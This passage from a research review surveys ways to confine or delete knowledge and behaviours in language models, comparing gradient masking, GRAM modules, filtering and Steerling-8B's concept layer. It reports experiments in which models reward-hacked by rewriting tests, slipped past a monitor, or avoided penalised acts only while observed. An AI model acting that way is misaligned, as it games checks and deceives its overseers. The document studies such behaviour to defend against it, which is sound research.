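| Method | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU (corrupts a finished model's representations of the subject) | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 |

The 350 steps contained 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as many as the original training data contained. This is strong evidence that the knowledge was mostly gone, since RMU's model needed only a seventh as much. The small lead over the weak filter is weaker evidence, because the masked model was also slightly worse at everything else. When the researchers started from a weakly filtered model with the same general loss, the two relearning curves met in the later stages.

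### GRAM and the four modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended routing to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward block. An operator can leave out the virology module for the public and include it for a vetted laboratory. The company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic, which as of July 2026 had not applied the method to its production models.

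GRAM is less strict than Selective Gradient Masking. A virology text always updates the virology module, but it also updates the shared parameters with a probability that the developer chooses. In tests on children's stories sorted by topic, raising this probability from 0 to 1 improved the model both on topics it was meant to keep and on topics it was meant to lose. The main experiment used 0.5, so half of the virology training also changed the shared parameters, which everyone would receive.

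Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict the same texts as well as the tested model does. The table shows the results for the children's stories. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be uncertain about the unwanted texts.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
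|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM comes very close to filtering, but 0.77 is a high score for a removed topic. A model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one, because most of them have nothing to do with aliens. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could still use the model for the removed purpose.

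The realistic version used 800-million-parameter models, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code (Lisp, standing in for a company's private codebase). GRAM again roughly matched five separately filtered models, while fine-tuning restored most of what MaxEnt had removed.

A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small adapter (a set of extra parameters) for each subject, did about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better in two situations. Several of its modules worked well together, whereas combining adapters generally made each of them worse. And when the researchers removed half of the labels, GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. A developer who has accurate labels and needs only one subject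 at a time has little reason to prefer GRAM.

Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With the other modules off, larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, and filtered models followed the same trend. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs.

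The trend in resistance to fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the simulated attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens on each subject, while the training data grew with the model. The attacker's data equaled about 22% of the original data on a subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. Larger models would probably have looked more resistant even if the separation had been no better.

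### Deleting a subject and removing a direction

Removing reserved parameters deletes part of the network itself, whereas intervening on a concept direction changes the numbers that the network computes for a particular text. A model without its virology module can probably still recognise from a few common words that a text is about viruses, but it has lost details that it would need to continue the text correctly.

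Cloud and colleagues showed this difference with images of handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained only on the digits 0 to 4 still encoded 5 to 9 well enough to reconstruct them accurately, so withholding the data did not keep the information out of the representation. Routing with a penalty on the size of the code did better. They routed 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and a new decoder trained on the second half could not reconstruct 0 to 4.

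Reserved parameters are therefore well suited to removing knowledge that takes many examples to learn. They are less convenient for monitoring, although Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity in a reserved region could serve as a warning. Deleting the parameters also doesn't stop a user from pasting the missing facts into a prompt. *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts that masked models will be as vulnerable to this as models trained on filtered data.

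### From subjects to dispositions

Deceptiveness is a tendency to act in a certain way, and it may use the same knowledge as honest behaviour. To sell a product, a model has to know the product, guess what the customer believes and write persuasively, whether it is honest or deceptive. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on gradient routing, raises the problem that texts expressing an abstract concept such as honesty also contain much else that a model should learn. If deceptive texts can update only the reserved parameters, deleting those parameters may remove some of that too. Absorption could also draw honest persuasion into the reserved region, much as "California" drew in Texas.

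The rest of the network may instead learn the shared skills from honest texts, so that the reserved region adds only the tendency to mislead. Deleting that region would then do little damage. But the model would still have every skill that deception requires, and a little training might restore the tendency. The biology model took 92 million tokens to recover because it had lost facts. In the earlier attempt to block emergent misalignment, continued fine-tuning on a few thousand examples brought the behaviour back.

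The argument for still trying to confine a concept is that penalties can teach a model to hide what it does. Cloud and colleagues showed this with an agent that could reach a diamond or a ghost on a grid. The supervisor could see which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes those were. When the supervisor penalised ghosts, the agent learned to avoid them only while observed. With routing, diamond episodes trained one module and ghost episodes another, and the supervisor then used only the diamond module. This steered the agent away from ghosts even when it was unobserved, and with labels for as few as 1% of the squares.

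Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried the idea on reward hacking, where a model cheats to earn its training reward. They gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles and asked it for both a solution and the program that tests it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor detected one kind of cheat, a test that accepts anything, and missed the others. Training on flagged answers updated only a removable adapter, while training on unflagged answers updated both that adapter and a second one that the researchers kept.

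Penalising flagged answers eliminated the cheat that the monitor recognised, but the model then removed a different check from the test in about 26% of its answers. With routing, the model cheated freely during training. After Ward and colleagues deleted the adapter, it cheated in 1.6% of its answers, compared with 4.7% before this training, and it solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly. This is a good result, but it doesn't test absorption. The model never took up the cheats that the monitor would have missed, because the one it had already found earned just as much reward.

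Better evidence on absorption comes from six toy tasks with a much smaller model. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to an answer about an object's colour, and the monitor missed "indeed". In some of the tasks, the model kept using undetected cheats throughout training, and deleting the adapter suppressed these cheats too. Ward and colleagues still describe their evidence for absorption as weak. Unlike *Beyond Data Filtering*, their paper did not find that gradients clearly separated between the two adapters.

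They also tested whether the adapter held a general tendency to cheat or only the trick from the puzzles, by giving the trained model two other programming tasks with nearly the same instructions.

| Task | Cheating before training | With the adapter | After deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| LeetCode | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |

On LeetCode, the model mostly cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its program, which had not been possible in the puzzles, so the adapter had learned something broader than one trick. But its effect on cheating depended heavily on the setting. In four of five versions with less familiar instructions, the adapter changed the rate of cheating by no more than about 2 percentage points, and deleting it lowered performance on the task by 3 to 7 points. The adapter, which Ward and colleagues meant to discard, had therefore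 also learned some useful skill.

Their last experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating, with a fifth of the cheats labeled. They then told the finished model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It never did, whereas the original model and one trained only on honest attempts each cheated about 30% of the time. Each method had only one training run, but the difference is large.

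Deletion alone can't explain this result, because the original model's parameters were unchanged and that model cheats when asked. The adapter that Ward and colleagues kept must have been counteracting the tendency to cheat. They also point out that ignoring an explicit instruction may be undesirable. If the same method were used to remove deception, the model might refuse to help a bank test its staff with a fake scam.

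## What separation costs and gains in capability

Forcing a network to keep a concept separate rules out some of the solutions it could have used for its main task. This can reduce its performance, or require extra compute to avoid that loss. The loss was easy to see in β-VAE, where a higher β usually improved separation but made images blurrier.

As the KL penalty grows, a linear model first drops the factors that contribute least to reconstruction. Suppose an image depends on three independent, normally distributed factors, and ignoring them would add 10, 4 and 1 respectively to the squared reconstruction error. If the loss is the squared error plus β times the KL term, the best code leaves an error of β/2 on each factor it encodes and ignores any factor that would add less than that. It therefore ignores the third factor when β exceeds 2, the second when β exceeds 8, and the first when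 β exceeds 20.

| β | Error from large factor | Error from medium factor | Error from small factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

At β = 4, the model has dropped the smallest factor. Rare subjects in a language model would also be at risk of being dropped, because they contribute little to the average loss. A penalty on the whole representation is therefore a bad way to make a model represent a rare hazard separately, since the total loss may be lower if the model doesn't represent the hazard at all.

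Supporters of disentanglement expected it to offset this loss by making later tasks easier to learn. Locatello and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training classifiers to recover the factors from their 12,000 models. For each model, they divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. They found no clear evidence that this ratio was higher for more disentangled models.

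In the same year, van Steenkiste and colleagues did find a benefit. They trained 3,600 networks on 360 representations to solve visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, where a grid of images follows a rule and one image is missing. Networks with more disentangled representations learned faster and from fewer examples. Both results could be right, because recovering an object's colour means learning one combination of dimensions, while solving the puzzles means working out which factors stay constant across several images.

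Montero and colleagues (2021) tested whether VAEs could reconstruct new combinations of familiar factors. They trained three kinds of VAE on two data sets with some combinations left out, such as squares on the right-hand side of the image. Regardless of how disentangled they were, the models could reconstruct only the easier missing combinations. Giving the decoder the true factors didn't help, so the problem was how the decoder used them. This fits the earlier finding that a VAE could reconstruct large objects at small angles without having seen any, because those images differed only mildly from its training data.

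Dittadi and colleagues (2021) tested transfer with a million simulated images of a robot and more than 1,800 real photographs. Disentanglement predicted performance well when the test images had factor values that were missing from the classifier's training data but present in the encoder's. It mattered much less when the images also differed from the encoder's training data. A safety monitor will often face the second situation, since a new kind of deception may be unlike anything the whole network was trained on.

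### How many directions a model can spare

The safety proposal doesn't need these benefits, but the loss in capability must be tolerable. If a language model has 4,096-dimensional activations, ten reserved directions take up 0.24% of the space. A random direction has on average 0.24% of its squared length in those ten dimensions, so removing that part of another concept's vector shortens it by about 0.12%.

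Steerling-8B can't reserve an exclusive direction for every named concept, because its 33,732 concepts outnumber its 4,096 dimensions by more than eight to one. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. Arranging the directions carefully wouldn't reduce the overlap by much, because the largest overlap among 33,732 vectors can't be lower than 0.0146.

These small overlaps add up when many concepts are active. If k concepts are active at strength 1 in random directions, the reading for an inactive concept is typically wrong by √k/64.

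| Concepts active at once | Typical error in a reading |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.09 |
| 160 | 0.20 |
| 33,732 | 2.9 |

The first two rows show Steerling-8B's limits for each token, first without its unnamed concepts and then with them. Overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active together, so it makes sense to give a handful of concepts their own places and let the others overlap.

Counting dimensions can badly underestimate the extra capacity and training that separation requires, though, because it ignores the features that concepts share. Suppose two subjects each need 100 features, and 80 of those are the same. A network that shares them needs 120 features, while one that keeps the subjects fully separate needs 200, or 67% more. The separate network must also learn the 80 common features twice, each time from only one subject's texts. If the subjects had only ten features in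 common, separation would increase the number of features from 190 to 200, or about 5%. Deception probably has more in common with honest persuasion than virology has with cookery, so separating deception may require more duplication than separating virology, even though deception needs no more space.

### The cost of reserving a place for a few concepts

The capability measurement for anchoring is the least informative. In Fraser's colour-mixing transformers, anchoring red left accuracy within 0.02 of an ordinary model's. One direction is 1.6% of their 64-dimensional space, a larger share than ten directions would be in a 4,096-dimensional space. But the task is simple enough that a network could lose some capacity and still solve it, and the experiment anchored only one concept.

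*Beyond Data Filtering* gives a much better estimate for Selective Gradient Masking, which confines a subject to reserved parameters. The researchers fitted curves of loss against compute for four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million parameters. They used the curves to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match each model from which they had removed biology. The table shows the difference between that estimate and the compute actually spent.

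| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | −5% | −38% |
| Weak filter (drops biology) | +10% | −7% |
| Strict filter (also drops neighbouring sciences) | +15% | −67% |

The method reserved only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer, yet the model lost more than a third of its effective training in the neighbouring sciences. Some loss is unavoidable because biology helps a model predict medical text, and even the weak filter caused a 7% loss. The rest presumably occurs because texts labelled as biology can't update the shared parameters. For a concept like deception, the 38% loss may be a better guide than the 5%.

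The 5% figure also makes the masked model look better than a comparison with the filtered models would. The ordinary model spent part of its training on biology, while the filtered models spent that time on other text and became better at it. Compared with the weakly filtered model, the masked model was about 14% behind in effective compute on general knowledge. In the bilingual test, which removed Spanish, the masked model predicted English stories about as well as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training.

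A developer can recover some of this performance by relaxing the separation. With looser masking and the reserved parameters still active, the penalty in the neighbouring sciences was 3%, and general knowledge was 1% better than in the ordinary model. However, deletion removed less biology knowledge, with a penalty of 88% compared with 99% under strict masking.

Improvements to the method have also made separation less harmful to capability. When the researchers trained a model on the same Wikipedia data with the original 2024 version of gradient routing, its final loss only matched what a weakly filtered model had reached 20% of the way through training. Much of the older method's harm to capability therefore came from how it blocked gradients, not from separation itself.

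GRAM, which adds a removable module for each subject, has a similar tradeoff between preserving general capability and removing restricted topics. When Roland and colleagues never let restricted topics update the shared parameters, the model's compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When they always allowed these updates, the ratios were 0.97 and 0.89, respectively.

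Adding modules did not worsen general performance. The ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88 as the number of removable topics rose from 4 to 20. This is lower than the 0.94 in the main stories experiment, probably because the removable topics always received a fifth of the training text here, which left less for everything else. With real text and half of the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

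Some of GRAM's apparent cost was an engineering problem. To save memory, the researchers added up gradients from several small batches before each update, which let gradients from general text leak into the modules. They corrected this in a test with 200-million-parameter models:

| Model | General text, simple procedure | General text, corrected procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 1.00 |
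| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.99 |

GRAM was 0.01 behind the ordinary model under either procedure. Each figure comes from a single run, so the true gap could easily be a few times larger, but it is probably still small at this model size. The four modules also add 40% to the feed-forward parameters a developer has to store, though a user who needs one subject activates only a quarter of the added parameters.

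GRAM compares best with filtering when a developer wants several versions of a model. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, so the five versions in the main experiment take five times as much compute to train as one. A single GRAM run produces all five, plus the other eleven combinations of its four modules. Unlike the gains in sample efficiency that earlier work hoped for, this saving doesn't depend on separation making the network better at its task.

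### The cost of passing everything through sparse features

Mack and colleagues measured a far larger drop in performance for Parity Bottleneck Layers, which turn the input to every feed-forward block into a few features from a fixed dictionary. They trained their models on 20 billion tokens, then found how many tokens an ordinary model of the same design needed to reach roughly the same loss.

| Model | Tokens, relative to ordinary | Time per token, relative to ordinary | Total cost |
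|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 times | 1.22 times | 8 times |
| 203 million parameters | 9.4 times | 1.47 times | 14 times |

Mack and colleagues' main estimate is that training with the bottleneck takes 8 to 14 times as much compute. By the same calculation, a version of the smaller model with a deeper hierarchy of features took about 19 times as much, since it needed 2.06 times as long per token. At equal loss, the bottleneck models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard benchmarks, or slightly better, and the researchers found no sign that the bottleneck limits what a model can learn.

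The table does not establish that the cost falls with size, because both comparisons use undertrained ordinary models. The usual recommendation is about 20 training tokens per parameter. When they reached the target loss, the smaller ordinary model had seen about 10 and the larger one only 2.3. Nobody knows what the ratio would be after full training.

A stricter kind of sparsity, in which most of a model's weights are zero, takes even more compute. Mack and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Gao and colleagues that such models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as ordinary ones. The sparse methods probably have a larger penalty than masking and GRAM because they constrain nearly every computation, whereas masking and GRAM constrain only what a network learns from a small part of its data.

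### Steerling-8B and the claim of a fixed offset

Steerling-8B seems to be an exception to this pattern, because it has tens of thousands of named concepts and its developers report only a small loss of capability. Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the concept layer. Some predicted the next token and others filled in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does. They concluded that the layer changes the scaling exponents by a small, fixed offset and that the loss from making models interpretable doesn't grow with scale.

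They fitted the best loss at each compute budget C with a power law, L = aCᵏ, where a more negative k means faster improvement. A second formula adds a floor, L∞, which the loss approaches as both the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D grow:

L = L∞ + A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ

| Model | Exponent k | Floor L∞ in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
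| Next token, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Masked tokens | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Masked tokens, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

A difference in scaling exponents changes the gap between two models as compute grows, so it isn't a fixed penalty. With the exponents for masked tokens, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the concept model's loss by 4.3% relative to the ordinary model's. Taken literally, this means models with the concept layer would eventually outperform ordinary ones. The same objection would apply to a small difference in the other direction, which would mean a penalty that kept growing.

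Madsen and colleagues plausibly attribute the steeper slope to unusually poor performance by the smallest concept models. The list of concepts stays the same length at every size, so the concept layer makes up 89% of a model whose main network has about 10 million parameters, but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This disadvantage shrinks as models grow, which makes them appear to improve faster. The fitted slopes therefore mostly fail to separate the effect of separation on capability from the effect of an oversized layer.

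The estimates of the floor, L∞, have the same problem. L∞ should mainly reflect how unpredictable the text is, and adding a concept layer cannot change that, yet the estimates fell by about 0.7 nats in both pairs. The interval for the masked-token model with concepts runs from 0.14 to 2.47 nats, so the data barely constrain the floor.

The range of compute was also narrow. The budgets Madsen and colleagues list for these experiments run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, though they describe the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget. Even the best model size is uncertain when extrapolated that far, because they give its scaling exponent for the finished masked-token models with concepts as 0.686 in the text and 0.503 in a table. Over a 250-fold increase in compute, the first exponent would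 make the best model about 44 times larger and the second about 16 times.

The formula with a floor predicted that Steerling-8B would reach a loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, much closer to that prediction than to the simple power law's 2.25. But an error of 0.11 nats isn't trivial. Even if the loss kept falling as fast as the power law implies, making up the difference would take about 1.8 times as much compute. More importantly, the formula was fitted only to models with concepts, so we can't use its accuracy to judge how an ordinary model would have done.

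We need the gap in loss between two large models that differ only in whether they have the concept layer. We can't get it from the floor for ordinary masked-token models, because we know that floor only to within an interval. An ordinary model could hardly have done better than Steerling-8B's loss of 2.72 if the floor is near the top of the interval, but it might have done much better if the floor is near the bottom.

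The 4% parameter overhead is a more reliable figure, and it would fall below 1% in a much larger model with the same list of concepts. But Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two vectors as long as the model's activations, so a million concepts would add about 8 billion parameters to Steerling-8B and double its size. Adding few parameters also doesn't guarantee a small loss of capability, as the masking results in the neighbouring sciences showed.

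### Benchmarks against other models

Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with models from other developers. They report that it scores within about 10% of those models' average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction training and six after it.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
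|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The claimed gap of about 10% holds for the first column, where the peers average 57.8, but in the second column Steerling-8B is 26% behind their average of 45.4. Steerling-8B beats two models in the first column, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but this is weak evidence of efficiency. Each was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate (six operations per parameter per token) took only slightly more compute than training Steerling-8B.

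These gaps don't show how much capability is lost to separation, because the models differ in almost everything else. Most of the peers' scores come from their developers, who may have used different test procedures. Steerling-8B's training text contained little mathematics or code, and an overly aggressive masking schedule lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak, though a later stage of training recovered much of the loss. An ordinary model with the same problems would also have scored badly, so the concept layer could be responsible for most of the gap or very little of it.

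Smaller experiments with matched models are more informative. In a run of 10 billion tokens, training a model to respond to steering changed its scores on five benchmarks by at most 1.6 percentage points. Removing the residual, the part of the representation that no concept accounts for, reduced capability much more. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the models lost nearly half of their margin above chance.

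Steerling-8B's modest cost therefore depends partly on keeping the residual, which is also where a copy of a deleted concept could survive.

Madsen and colleagues also found that all four of their interpretability measures improved with compute, which would be a gain if it continued. The evidence is mixed for the independence loss, the most relevant measure here, where lower is better. A fit based on compute alone predicted a loss of 2.16 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was lower, at 1.55. A fit based on parameters and tokens described the small models more accurately, but its prediction of 0.62 for Steerling-8B was too low. After instruction training, the model's loss was higher than both predictions.

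### Why some researchers expect a large cost

Madsen and colleagues write that interpretability researchers have long worried that making models more interpretable would make them less capable. They cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 work, among others, although Rudin called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Some alignment researchers are more pessimistic about separation during training. One considers gradient routing valuable but was unsure whether methods like it could ever cost less than ten times as much as ordinary training. Another pointed out that earlier modular networks never caught on because a combined network that could share all its parameters always did better.

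The newer masking results are evidence against a tenfold penalty for separating one or a few subjects, at least in small models. Mack and colleagues did measure a penalty of that size for methods that force most of the computation through sparse features. The sceptics' argument about sharing remains strong for behaviours. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, and they tested only bodies of knowledge with recognisable texts.

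Either side could still be right about larger models. Selective Gradient Masking has been tested on models with up to 254 million parameters, and GRAM on models with up to 5 billion. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took more than 100 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, and current frontier models are larger still. A 5% penalty would be easy to justify for a model that might otherwise help someone make a weapon, but a developer facing a tenfold penalty would probably choose filtering or a monitor instead.

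A direct test of the Steerling claim would be to train the same model without the concept layer, on the same data and schedule. The original pretraining run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so repeating it at full size would be expensive for an academic group but cheap for a frontier laboratory. A less expensive test would be to train several pairs of models, with and without the layer, at 1 to 3 billion parameters and well beyond the training budgets in the scaling study. This would show whether the gap in loss was growing, shrinking or staying the same.
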